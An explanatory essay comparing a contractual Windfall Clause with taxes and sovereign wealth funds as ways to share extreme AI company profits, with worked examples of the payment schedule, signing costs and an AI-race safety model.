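# Sharing AI Company Profits by Contract or by Law

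## The case for contracts over laws, and the terms it uses

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them. If these systems come to do most of the work that people now do for pay, money that employers spend on wages could go instead to the systems' owners, who might be few. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) calls the extreme case a windfall, meaning yearly profits of roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The paper found no company in history that had reached that level. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06%. Some AI developers still lose money. Internal OpenAI documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees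 with Bernie it might be time*).

O'Keefe and his co-authors, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed using a contract to prepare for a windfall. Under a Windfall Clause, an AI firm, called the signatory, promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. It makes the promise to a distributor, a body that receives the money and passes the benefit on. Others would rather legislate, through either a tax or a government-owned investment fund that holds shares in AI companies. Advocates of the contract can argue that it is more workable than legislation. Judging that claim requires a little company law and a clear idea of what there is to share.

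### Shares, boards and duties

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of it, and usually gets a tenth of the votes at shareholders' meetings and a tenth of any dividend, which is profit paid out to shareholders. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends. They put the money back into the business, and their shareholders hope to gain by selling their shares at a higher price.

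A company can also issue new shares to someone else. If the company in the example issues another 100 shares to a public fund, the holder of 10 shares now has 10 out of 200, so the stake falls from 10% to 5%. Investors call this dilution. The company pays out no cash, but the fund now owns half of the company's future earnings.

Shareholders elect a board of directors, who appoint the chief executive and make the biggest decisions. Because directors handle other people's money, the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. American courts leave directors some room to give profits away, though a strict reading of that duty might seem to forbid it. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to decisions that directors make in good faith, on an informed basis and without a personal interest. O'Keefe and colleagues give a standard reason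 for the rule: directors who expected a judge to second-guess every failed venture would avoid risk, and shareholders would earn less. Most of their legal analysis concerns Delaware, where a large plurality of major American corporations have their legal home.

The duty is looser still in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one. This legal structure gives directors more room to be generous, but it does not require them to share a specific amount.

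### Profits, ownership and control

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ in whether they would hand over profits, ownership or control. A claim on yearly profits pays out only in years when the company makes a profit. Shares in the company can be worth a great deal even while it loses money, if buyers expect profits later. Control is the power to decide what the company does, through votes and board seats. Ownership usually brings some control, but a company can issue non-voting shares, and a regulator can block a product without owning any shares.

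People often use the word "democratising" both for spreading the profits of AI and for giving the public a say in how companies develop and use AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate projects. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026 aims at both, since it would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, with votes and board seats attached. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) distinguishes the bill's two aims, democratic control and a return to the public from rising valuations, and praises both but rejects Sanders's way of reaching them.

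The Windfall Clause shares a company's profits but does not change who controls it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and say that even a version of the Clause that paid in shares would use non-voting ones. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning regard this as a serious gap. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, they argue that whoever owns a business worth more than 1% of world output will have correspondingly great political power, and that a payment made after the fact does little to change the forces that produced the inequality. This is a strong objection to the Clause as a complete policy for AI. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a contract is a good way to move money, though it still matters there because a firm with that much power might decline to pay.

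### Five ways of sharing

The Windfall Clause is one instrument among several, and they differ mainly in whose agreement they require and who can undo them.

The simplest way for a company to share profits is a gift. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière, which had made huge profits on uranium from the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a check for social welfare there, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits. Because the check was a gift, nobody could have demanded it beforehand or insisted on a second one.

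A company can instead write a limit on profits into its own founding documents. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. But the people with power to amend those documents can change the limit. A contract is harder to undo because the company owes the money to an outsider, who would have to agree to cancel the obligation.

A tax doesn't need a company's agreement, so it also applies to companies that would never sign a contract. Governments normally collect taxes in cash, but under an equity tax the company would pay in its own shares. Writers for the LPE Project, a forum for scholars of law and political economy, defend that idea by citing a 1929 case in which the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

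A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds assets, however the state acquires them. A government can buy shares for the fund, tax companies to fill it, or accept shares as a gift. Norway built a fund of more than $1 trillion from oil money. According to Fortune (2026), Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to plan AI-focused funds.

Contracts and laws can therefore distribute AI profits in much the same way. A distributor under a Windfall Clause could pay everything it receives to national governments, or hold shares and pay out dividends as a state fund might. The dispute is about how the obligation is created and what keeps it binding.

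### The argument in three premises

At full strength the argument for contracts runs as follows.

1. Firms will agree to terms in a contract that they would fight in a statute, and legislatures are not passing such statutes.
2. A court would hold a firm to its promise once the promise became costly.
3. A firm can make such a contract without wronging its other shareholders, whereas a compulsory transfer takes from them.

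Contracts, on this view, are the more workable way to share extreme AI profits.

The premise about consent has the most obvious appeal. A shorter paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), says the Clause depends only on convincing individual firms, "not political majorities". A firm that signs also gets credit with employees, customers and officials for volunteering, which it does not get for paying its taxes.

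The record in Washington gives some support to the second half of the premise. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) lists the Sanders bill and Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an AI Horizon Fund, which technology firms would finance, as proposals. But the same paper notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has stressed the part taxation could play if AI displaces workers, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a fund to spread ownership of AI capital. These statements seem at odds with the claim that such executives would fight any statute, though they may be easy to make while no bill that sets a rate is close to passing. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

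One of the main reasons O'Keefe and colleagues give for signing is that a firm that earned a windfall without having signed would face intense pressure for taxation or outright expropriation. But if legislatures really are incapable of acting, the firm has little reason to fear this, and so less reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They predict both a public backlash strong enough to worry firms and corporate lobbying strong enough to defeat a tax, and they concede in a footnote that it is hard to say which would win. The premise that legislatures cannot act works best when a statute is unlikely this year but plausible enough later that a board would sign to prevent it.

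Enforcement is a separate problem because payment may be decades off. Signing costs a firm little now, but paying could cost it hundreds of billions of dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues think the promise would bind under American contract law, and *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the Clause under English law, treats neither directors' duties nor the lack of anything given in return as a serious obstacle. Even if the contract is valid, somebody would have to enforce it against a firm that O'Keefe and colleagues say would by then be "one of the most powerful agents in the world". They list ways such a firm might try to avoid paying, from hunting for loopholes to bribing or threatening judges. A tax authority would face the same opponent, but unlike a distributor, it already has powers to audit, fine and seize.

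Under a contract, the board consents for the company when the promise costs little, and people who buy shares later can take the published promise into account in the price. A compulsory transfer has neither feature. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that if the US government simply acquired shares in AI firms, the owners could challenge this as a taking, a seizure of private property for which the Constitution requires just compensation. But ordinary corporate taxes also take from shareholders without asking them, and few people think each one is a wrong. The LPE Project writers want courts to treat an equity tax the same way. A board can also consent without every investor agreeing, and someone who bought shares before the signing and disliked the promise could sell but not veto it. The premise holds only if there is a morally or legally important difference between a cost that directors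 accept on an investor's behalf and one that a legislature imposes.

### What "workable" means

A route is workable here if it is likely to come into force, firms are then likely to pay, and the payments would raise enough. Workability does not cover whether the result is fair or the money is well spent, so a very workable scheme could still be a bad one.

All three conditions have to hold together, and a rough product shows how:

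expected money = chance of adoption × fraction of the debt that firms pay × amount owed

In an invented example, a firm earns a windfall in a year when there is a 30% chance that it will have signed a contract. It would owe $100 billion under the contract and pay half, so the contract's expected value is $15 billion. A tax has only a 5% chance of passing, but firms would pay 90% of a $250 billion bill, so its expected value is $11.25 billion. The contract has the higher expected value even though the bill is smaller and less of it would be paid. If the tax had a 10% chance of passing, however, its expected value would be $22.5 billion. With numbers like these, the case for contracts depends heavily on a forecast of whether a tax will pass.

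The factors also affect one another. O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to find the Clause tolerable largely because substantial payments begin only at profits that almost nobody expects to earn. A lower threshold would raise more money, but fewer firms would sign. Delay also makes firms harder to sign up, since one that already expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

"Enough" is the vaguest of the conditions. O'Keefe and colleagues ask that payments be large enough to significantly ease the problems that motivate the Clause, such as lost jobs and extreme inequality. Those problems could arise without any single firm earning a windfall. Under their illustrative schedule, a firm owes nothing until its profits pass 0.1% of gross world product, so ten firms that each earned 0.09% would together earn 0.9% and owe nothing. A tax can have the same gap, but a legislature can lower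 the threshold without the firms' consent.

### What the Clause's authors claim

The three-premise argument makes a stronger claim than the Clause's designers do. In the 2019 paper they allow that taxation "might be overall preferable". In the longer report, which OpenAI helped to fund, they write that measures from democratic institutions are often more legitimate than private ones, and that compliance might be higher with a tax than with the Clause. They do not offer the Clause as a substitute for taxation. As a private contract, it could not stop a government from taxing the same profits. If a well-designed, broadly legitimate global tax is ever introduced, they tentatively recommend that it replace the Clause's obligation.

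Their case for the contract is mostly about timing and reach. In 2020 they judged that an enforceable tax on AI windfalls, with the proceeds going to the whole world, was not politically feasible, but that a conversation about voluntary commitments might be. A national tax would mostly benefit citizens of the country that levied it, probably a rich one already, whereas a distributor under the contract could spend the money anywhere. They also hoped that a promise made early would withstand lobbying better than a tax that legislators tried to pass once a firm had its windfall. They still wrote of the contract that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

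## The Windfall Clause: what a firm would promise to pay

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop machines far more capable than humans only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought a company could follow it and still make money. The company might promise that its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and that everyone in the world would share anything above that equally.

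In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe presented the Windfall Clause as a project to advance Bostrom's principle. His group had been working on it for about a year. Bostrom had suggested that a firm give away everything above a ceiling, but a firm that reached the ceiling would then have no financial reason to earn more. O'Keefe's group replaced the ceiling with a schedule, the windfall function, under which the firm owes a growing share of its profits. In their illustrative version, the firm always keeps at least half of each additional dollar.

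### The parties and the trigger

The full 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues defines a firm as any entity that builds or uses, or tries to build or use, AI systems capable of earning a windfall. A university or a nation could qualify, though the report concentrates on private companies because they lead the field. Since the definition includes users of AI, a drug company or a bank could sign if it expected to make a fortune with somebody else's system.

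The shorter 2019 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues calls the promise an *ex ante* commitment, meaning that it should be in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of a windfall. Each year after signing, the firm takes its income before income tax from its consolidated accounts, which combine the parent company with its subsidiaries. It divides that profit by an estimate of gross world product from a body named in the contract, such as the World Bank. The percentage determines what the firm owes the distributor.

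### What the schedule has to achieve

O'Keefe and colleagues list six properties of a good windfall function. It should be transparent, so that outsiders can easily check whether the firm has paid. It should also be scale-sensitive, which is why they measure profits against the world economy. A profit that looks like a windfall today might look modest in an economy several times larger. O'Keefe also stresses the relative size of profits over their absolute size in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*.

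The payments should also be adequate to the problems that motivate the Clause, and they should start small, before the firm reaches a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues call this early start a pre-windfall commitment. They argue that small payments get the firm used to paying, give the distributor practice at spending, and let the two sides settle procedures while little money is at stake. Small payments also make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. But O'Keefe and colleagues admit that early payments may put some firms off signing.

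The last two properties protect the firm. Incentive alignment means a signatory should always end up with more money when it earns more, so it has no reason to hold its profits down. Competitiveness means signing should not leave the firm unable to reinvest or too weak to keep up with rivals that did not sign.

These aims conflict. Higher payments are more adequate but less competitive, and a formula with many adjustments for fairness is harder for outsiders to check. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their own schedule only as a proof of concept and say an ideal one might look very different.

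### The illustrative schedule

The schedule works like income tax brackets: each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar amounts in the right-hand column are based on a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round figure close to its present level.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Owed on profit inside the bracket | Bracket in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
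| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

If *p* is the firm's profit as a percentage of gross world product, the amount it owes, also as a percentage of gross world product, is:

- 0, if *p* is 0.1 or less
- 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1), if *p* is between 0.1 and 1
- 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1), if *p* is between 1 and 10
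- 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10), if *p* is above 10

O'Keefe and colleagues chose the rates to resemble what companies already pay. The 1% rate is about the share of profits that a typical large American company gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below both the American corporate tax rate and the world average, so a firm with a windfall would in effect pay corporate tax twice. They find it hard to imagine any firm reaching the top bracket, because even with a profit margin of 20%, it would have to take in at least half of all the revenue in the world.

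In the first example, a firm's profits equal 2% of gross world product. The firm owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes 1%, which comes to 0.009% of gross world product. On the remaining 1% it owes 20%, which comes to 0.2% of gross world product. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or about 10% of the firm's profits.

The second example puts this into dollars. A firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, in 2010 dollars, when an OECD forecast puts gross world product at $268 trillion. The authors picked the profit figure only to make the illustration easy. They picked the year from AI researchers' projections of when AI would outperform people at all economically relevant tasks. The firm owes:

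- nothing on its first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, again a little under 10% of profits. About 95% of it comes from the 20% bracket. Under Bostrom's version, with a ceiling of $1 trillion in the same dollars, the firm would owe $4 trillion.

The amount owed depends heavily on the forecast of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues note that output could exceed the forecast if the forecast leaves out the effects of advanced AI. If AI doubled output to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would be 0.93% of gross world product, which falls in the 1% bracket, and the firm would owe $44.64 billion, less than a tenth as much. This drop follows directly from scale-sensitivity, and whether it is a flaw depends on who receives the extra output. A world twice as rich can better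 afford to support people who lose their jobs, but those people would not automatically share in its wealth.

Because the payment is calculated yearly, a firm with uneven profits can owe more than a firm that earns the same total steadily. If world output stays level, a firm that earns 2% of gross world product in one year and nothing in the next owes 0.209% of a year's gross world product over the two years, while a firm that earns 1% in both years owes 0.018%. O'Keefe and colleagues say that their schedule gives firms no sudden reason to keep profits down, because the total owed rises smoothly. The total does rise smoothly, but the rate on the next dollar jumps from 1% to 20% at the windfall line, so a firm near the line could save a great deal by bringing spending forward or putting income off until a leaner year. Averaging profits over several years would remove most of that incentive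 but would make the calculation more complicated.

### Who would owe money now

O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had 2018 profits above the 0.1% line, so no technology firm would have owed anything. One technology firm is now above the line, but it is a supplier to the AI developers.

Nvidia designs the chips that many developers use to train and run their models. NVIDIA (2026) reported income before tax of $141.45 billion for the year to January 2026. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported $141.41 billion for the six months to July alone, up from $53.12 billion in the same months a year earlier. Replacing the earlier six months with the later six in the annual figure gives about $229.7 billion for the twelve months to July 2026.

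That is 0.19% of a gross world product of $120 trillion, which puts Nvidia in the 1% bracket. It would owe 1% of the $109.7 billion above the $120 billion threshold, or about $1.1 billion. Other estimates of world output change this amount little. Nvidia would owe $1.2 billion if world output were $110 trillion and $1.0 billion if it were $130 trillion. For comparison, it returned about $26 billion to its shareholders in the three months to July. Any other company with a pre-tax profit above $120 billion would owe on the same terms, at $1 billion for every further $100 billion of profit.

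Nvidia would have to earn about five times as much as it does now to reach the 20% bracket. It reported operating income, the profit from its ordinary business before tax and investment gains, of $77.5 billion for the quarter to October 2026. That was more than double the figure a year earlier and brought the total for the last four quarters to about $239 billion. Reaching $1.2 trillion a year would take between two and three more doublings. Companies rarely keep growing at that pace, but at least one company is now closer to a windfall, as O'Keefe and colleagues define it, than any was in 2018.

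The companies usually discussed in debates about sharing AI profits would owe nothing, because even their sales were running well below the $120 billion line in spring 2026. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, puts OpenAI's reported revenue at about $2 billion a month in March and Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion in May. Large profits are further off. In 2025 Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

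Investors nevertheless expect both companies to become very profitable. Peterson calculated how profitable they would have to be to justify the prices investors paid that year, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. In his main case, investors want a 15% yearly return and the companies eventually keep 25% of their revenue as free cash flow, the money left after costs, taxes and investment. OpenAI would then need about $330 billion of free cash flow in the tenth year, and Anthropic about $367 billion.

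Profit before tax would be higher than free cash flow, but even twice those amounts would be well below $1.2 trillion, and growth in world output will probably have raised that threshold by then. So investors could be right about both companies without either earning a windfall. At the higher prices under discussion in autumn 2026, roughly $1.4 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the two would need about $1.3 trillion of free cash flow between them, which would bring each closer to the windfall threshold. A lab that signed the illustrative Clause today would mostly be promising money it would owe only if its profits exceeded those its investors have already paid for. AI could therefore make its owners extremely rich while the distributor received very little.

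### Market value, shares and caps

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several other designs. The simplest one changes the rates or the number of brackets, or lets the rate rise smoothly. Another sets easier terms for firms that are more likely to earn a windfall, because the same promise costs them more in expectation. This might persuade the strongest firms to sign, but it would collect less from the firms most likely to owe anything.

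A bigger change would base the obligation on market value, the total price of a company's shares. O'Keefe and colleagues call this "especially promising" because managers can't easily push down the share price without upsetting shareholders. But they note that a firm could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

Anthropic shows how serious that drawback could be. If a clause applied the profit brackets to market value, which nobody has proposed, Anthropic would owe about $8.5 billion at its current value of $965 billion, or 0.8% of a year's world output. That is nearly twice its revenue for all of 2025, when it made a large loss. At a value of $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion. It would owe the same again the following year even if its value had not risen, because market value, unlike annual profit, carries over from year to year. A clause based on market value would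 therefore need its own schedule, perhaps one that charged the firm only when its value reached a new high.

It would also need a reliable price. A private company has no daily share price, only the price investors paid in its latest funding round. Peterson points out that these investors often buy preferred shares, which carry protections that other shares lack, so applying their price to every share can overstate what the whole company is worth.

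Paying in shares solves the cash problem. Under a share-based clause, the firm issues new shares to the distributor once its profit or market value passes a set level. In the example above, Anthropic could meet its $8.5 billion bill with new shares worth just under 1% of the company, without spending any of the cash it needs for computing. Existing shareholders bear the cost because their stakes are diluted.

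The main reason O'Keefe and colleagues favour shares, though, is that a cash clause could deter new investors. Anyone funding a signatory would know that the distributor will take 20% or even 50% of the highest profits, and may prefer a rival that never signed. The most public-spirited firms could then raise less capital than their competitors. If the distributor holds ordinary shares instead, the firm can sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall. They call this their best current answer to the problem, but concede that it may require changing the company's charter.

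The drawback of this solution is that a firm could repeatedly put new investors ahead of the distributor, until little is left for the distributor's shares. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the managers would owe fiduciary duties to the distributor as a shareholder. That gives it some protection, but probably less than a fixed debt would, since managers could argue that each new round of funding was good for the company as a whole.

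Shares also produce a different pattern of payments. To receive the same 9.8% of profits as in the 2060 example, the distributor would need 9.8% of the company, or about 11 new shares for every 100 existing ones. If profits later doubled, it would still own 9.8%, whereas the cash schedule would give it about 15% of profits. If profits fell back below the windfall line, the distributor would keep its 9.8%, while a cash clause would pay almost nothing. It would receive dividends only if the board decided to pay them, although it might be able to sell the shares.

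A firm could set this up with contingent convertible bonds. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a convertible bond can turn into shares. A contingent convertible bond turns into shares only if a stated event happens, in this case the firm's first windfall profit. The firm would give the distributor the bonds at the start, with the conversion terms written into them, so the distributor would not have to wait for a future board to approve new shares.

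Another option is to cap investors' returns. The contract limits the total dividends that any one share can ever receive, and everything above the limit goes to the distributor. The closest model is OpenAI's 2019 limit on its first investors' returns. A cap affects individual fortunes more directly than a charge on the whole firm, because it limits what goes to investors who have already made enormous gains and spares those who bought in recently. But it leaves a class of shareholders who can never receive another dividend, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect this to cause legal and practical complications. It also doesn't affect a shareholder who sells at a huge profit before the company has paid any dividends.

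Their last variation would adjust for tax. The illustrative schedule applies to profits before tax, so a firm with a windfall would pay the Clause's 20% on top of its corporate tax, unless it could deduct the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an American rule that lets a company deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income. If taxable income matched reported profit, payments under the schedule would pass that limit once profits exceeded about 1.9% of gross world product. Above that, the firm would owe tax on some of the money it had given away. They left tax out of the schedule because it was complex, but said some adjustment might prove necessary.

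### Is profit the right thing to measure?

Profit is a practical trigger because companies already calculate it, auditors check it, and a firm that has made a profit can usually afford to pay. But it is a poor measure of how much a company or its owners have gained from AI.

A company's profit is its income minus its costs. Research and wages normally count as costs in the year the company pays for them, while the cost of a data centre is spread over the years the company uses it. A lab that put all its spare income into research could therefore become the dominant company in its field and owe nothing. OpenAI seems likely to spend heavily for some time. Peterson cites a Financial Times report of a private presentation that projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. If the spending works, it should produce larger profits later, and the lab will pay then. But the lab's power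 would grow in the meantime, and its shareholders could already have sold their shares at a high price. A trigger based on market value would deal with this much better.

Accounting rules can also change reported profit by large amounts when the business itself has hardly changed. Peterson reports that Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was about $42 billion, far larger than its operating loss, and that most of it was a non-cash charge connected with the company's financing. Gains on shares in other companies accounted for about $31 billion of Nvidia's $229.7 billion in pre-tax profit. A clause could avoid both distortions by counting only operating income. But AI companies also take stakes in businesses that use their technology, so a firm could then collect much of its windfall through those stakes without owing anything on it.

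Asked in a 2019 talk when the Clause might fail, O'Keefe raised a different worry. He thought it more likely that firms would start serving insiders, while shareholders lost the power to vote out or sue the directors. Large pay packages for managers and staff would then lower the profit that the Clause counts. He also considered an economy so abundant that money mattered little, where a firm might reward its owners with vouchers for its own services. He thought the Clause could cover such benefits too, but a schedule written in percentages of profit would need a way to price them.

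The most difficult problem is that the gains may go to companies other than the ones that build the models. Peterson notes that the makers of a very productive technology may capture little of its value if other firms control what they need to sell it. In 2025 about 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and the cloud companies kept roughly 16% of those sales as fees. Customers may also capture the value instead. OpenAI's GPT-5 model proposed protein-making experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and the two companies reported a 40% cut in production costs for one system. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. The companies have published no terms that would give OpenAI a share of the sales.

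Some of these outcomes would be harmless. If competition drives down the price of AI and millions of customers benefit, a Windfall Clause might never pay out, but only because nobody has earned the concentrated profits it was meant to share. The clause would fail if those profits went to a company that had not signed, such as a chip designer, a cloud provider or a drug maker. O'Keefe and colleagues' broad definition of a firm would let such companies join, but somebody would have to guess years ahead which of them to ask, and each would have to agree.

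## Why a firm would agree, and when it would refuse

A contract needs the board's consent. O'Keefe and colleagues think a board might agree because signing would improve the firm's reputation, make hiring easier and lower the risk of harsh treatment by governments, at a cost that looks small and remote.

### What a signature could buy

Companies already give money away in the hope of goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies that link such giving to better financial results, though the link may exist partly or wholly because profitable companies have more to give. On hiring, they cite protests by Google and Microsoft staff against some uses of their employers' AI, and a study which found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. In his 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe said that employees' enthusiasm,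 and whether managers liked the idea, would largely determine whether firms signed. But AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so a large promise would also reduce what those employees earn.

A firm's political motive for agreeing is fear of punitive taxes or expropriation, at home or abroad. A foreign government that expected money under the Clause would have less reason to seize the firm's local assets, and other countries that expected money might object to a seizure.

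Firms do seem to want goodwill of this kind. Anthropic pledged shares to a public-benefit fund in October 2026, when, as Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, the company was about to sell shares to the public and people were growing more hostile to AI. It is less clear whether a Windfall Clause would earn as much goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues call a signature a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions, yet they argue to boards that signing costs very little. If a promise is nearly free, outsiders have little reason to believe that the firm means it.

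Timing gives a firm a reason to sign, because any goodwill starts at once while payment comes later or never, and money now is worth more than money later. Unfortunately, this also appeals to a board that plans to benefit from the goodwill and then contest the payment.

### The price of a remote promise

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues return to their example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060 and owes $488.12 billion. They suppose that a firm deciding in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching that profit, and that if it does, it will owe the same amount every year forever. They then discount the payments, counting a future dollar as worth less than a present one, at 10% a year, roughly the return investors expect from internet software companies.

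In their formula, each year of delay multiplies a payment by 0.9. An endless series of equal payments is then worth ten times its first payment, so:

expected cost = chance of a windfall × $488.12 billion × 0.9^(years until the first payment) × 10

Over 41 years, 0.9 multiplied by itself comes to about 0.0133. If the windfall were certain, the promise would cost $64.9 billion in 2019. At a 1% chance it costs about $649 million. That is around 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away that year. (The usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 each year, which would raise the estimate to about $1.1 billion.)

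The result depends heavily on two guesses. The table keeps the formula and the yearly payment and changes only the odds and the date.

| First payment | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| In 41 years | $0.65 billion | $6.5 billion |
| In 20 years | $5.9 billion | $59 billion |
| In 10 years | $17 billion | $170 billion |

If a firm had a 10% chance of owing this money in ten years, its promise would cost about $170 billion, some 260 times the original estimate. Bringing the first payment forward by 31 years multiplies the cost by 26, and raising the odds to 10% multiplies it by another 10.

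A cost of $170 billion looks too high for a leading AI company. On the assumptions in the bottom right of the table, the chance of a windfall would be worth $1.7 trillion, which is more than the whole of Anthropic was worth when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The shares sold for $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and 846.84 million shares make up 5% of the company, according to the Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Together these figures imply a total value of about $1.4 trillion. Investors evidently expect a windfall to be less likely, later or smaller than the table assumes. But even a 2% chance in ten years puts the cost at $34 billion, about 50 times the figure that made signing look like ordinary corporate charity.

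In this example, the promise always costs a little under 10% of what the prospect of a windfall is worth, and the shareholders keep the rest. But as that prospect becomes more valuable, the cost grows relative to the benefits. A better reputation might easily be worth $649 million to a large company, but it is much harder to believe that it would be worth $34 billion, let alone $170 billion.

So signing has a low expected cost only while a windfall looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this in 2020 and warned that "the clock is ticking". They add that a firm should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises, because its managers owe duties to its shareholders. They use this point to reassure firms that worry about seeming to boast, since a signature, if anything, suggests that the firm does not expect a windfall soon. But this is bad for the distributor, because the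 firms most willing to sign are the least likely to owe anything. The boards of the leading firms can probably no longer sign with almost no thought about the cost.

The political motive is more convincing, because the danger of a punitive tax grows with profits. Suppose a government might take half of a firm's windfall, and signing would cost the firm 10% of it. If the firm would owe the tax in addition to its payment under the Clause, signing is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the tax by at least 20 percentage points. The probability and timing of the windfall don't affect this threshold, since both the tax and the Clause apply only if the windfall arrives.

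But 20 points is a lot to expect from one firm's signature. A legislature that wanted to tax AI profits would probably tax the whole industry, including the firms that had signed. Each firm would gain from a calmer political climate whether or not it had signed, so it would prefer that its rivals sign instead.

### Signing to make a race safer

A firm might also sign because the promise changes how its rivals behave. Companies racing to build powerful AI have a reason to neglect safety, and that reason weakens if the winner has to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a Windfall Clause to a mathematical model of an AI race, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, to work out when firms would sign for this reason.

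Each firm in the model has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The firm with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the race ends without a disaster. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, the firm doesn't care who wins.

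Suppose that *e* is 0.5, that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its nearest rival's, and that both firms know this. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. The rival would earn about *s* − 0.2 by overtaking and 0.5*s* by losing, so it does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above 0.4. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. More generally, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

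If both firms sign, the winner gives part of the prize to good causes. A second number in the model, *d*, measures how much the firms dislike this use of the money. A donated dollar is worth 1 − *d* to the winner and the losers alike, so there is less to gain from winning. The rival is then less tempted to overtake, and the leader can be safer.

If *d* is 0.3 in the same example, a pledge of 68% of the prize lets the leader choose complete safety. This removes the 60% chance of disaster, so the leader's expected payoff doubles, from 0.40 to about 0.80, despite the pledge.

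Bova and colleagues also consider firms that must decide whether to sign before anyone knows who is ahead. With two firms, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and *e* at 0.5, their formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm if there is no clause. A clause that gives away the whole prize removes the danger and leaves each firm with 1 − *d*. Both firms gain from signing if *d* is below about 0.42.

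With five firms instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 45% and the expected payoff falls to 0.33. Firms then gain from signing if *d* is below 0.67. A more dangerous race makes not signing worse, so firms in the model sign more often. With five firms, they would sign even if they liked the donation less than a rival's victory.

A leader with a big enough advantage would refuse. If its lead in the two-firm example were 0.5 or more, it could be completely safe and still win, so the clause would only cost it money. Leaders in closer races often gain from signing even after everyone's capabilities are known. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms signing early would have little reason to pull out later.

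That conclusion applies only during the race. Once a firm has won, it has already benefited from a safer race, so paying only costs it money. The model assumes that the winner pays anyway.

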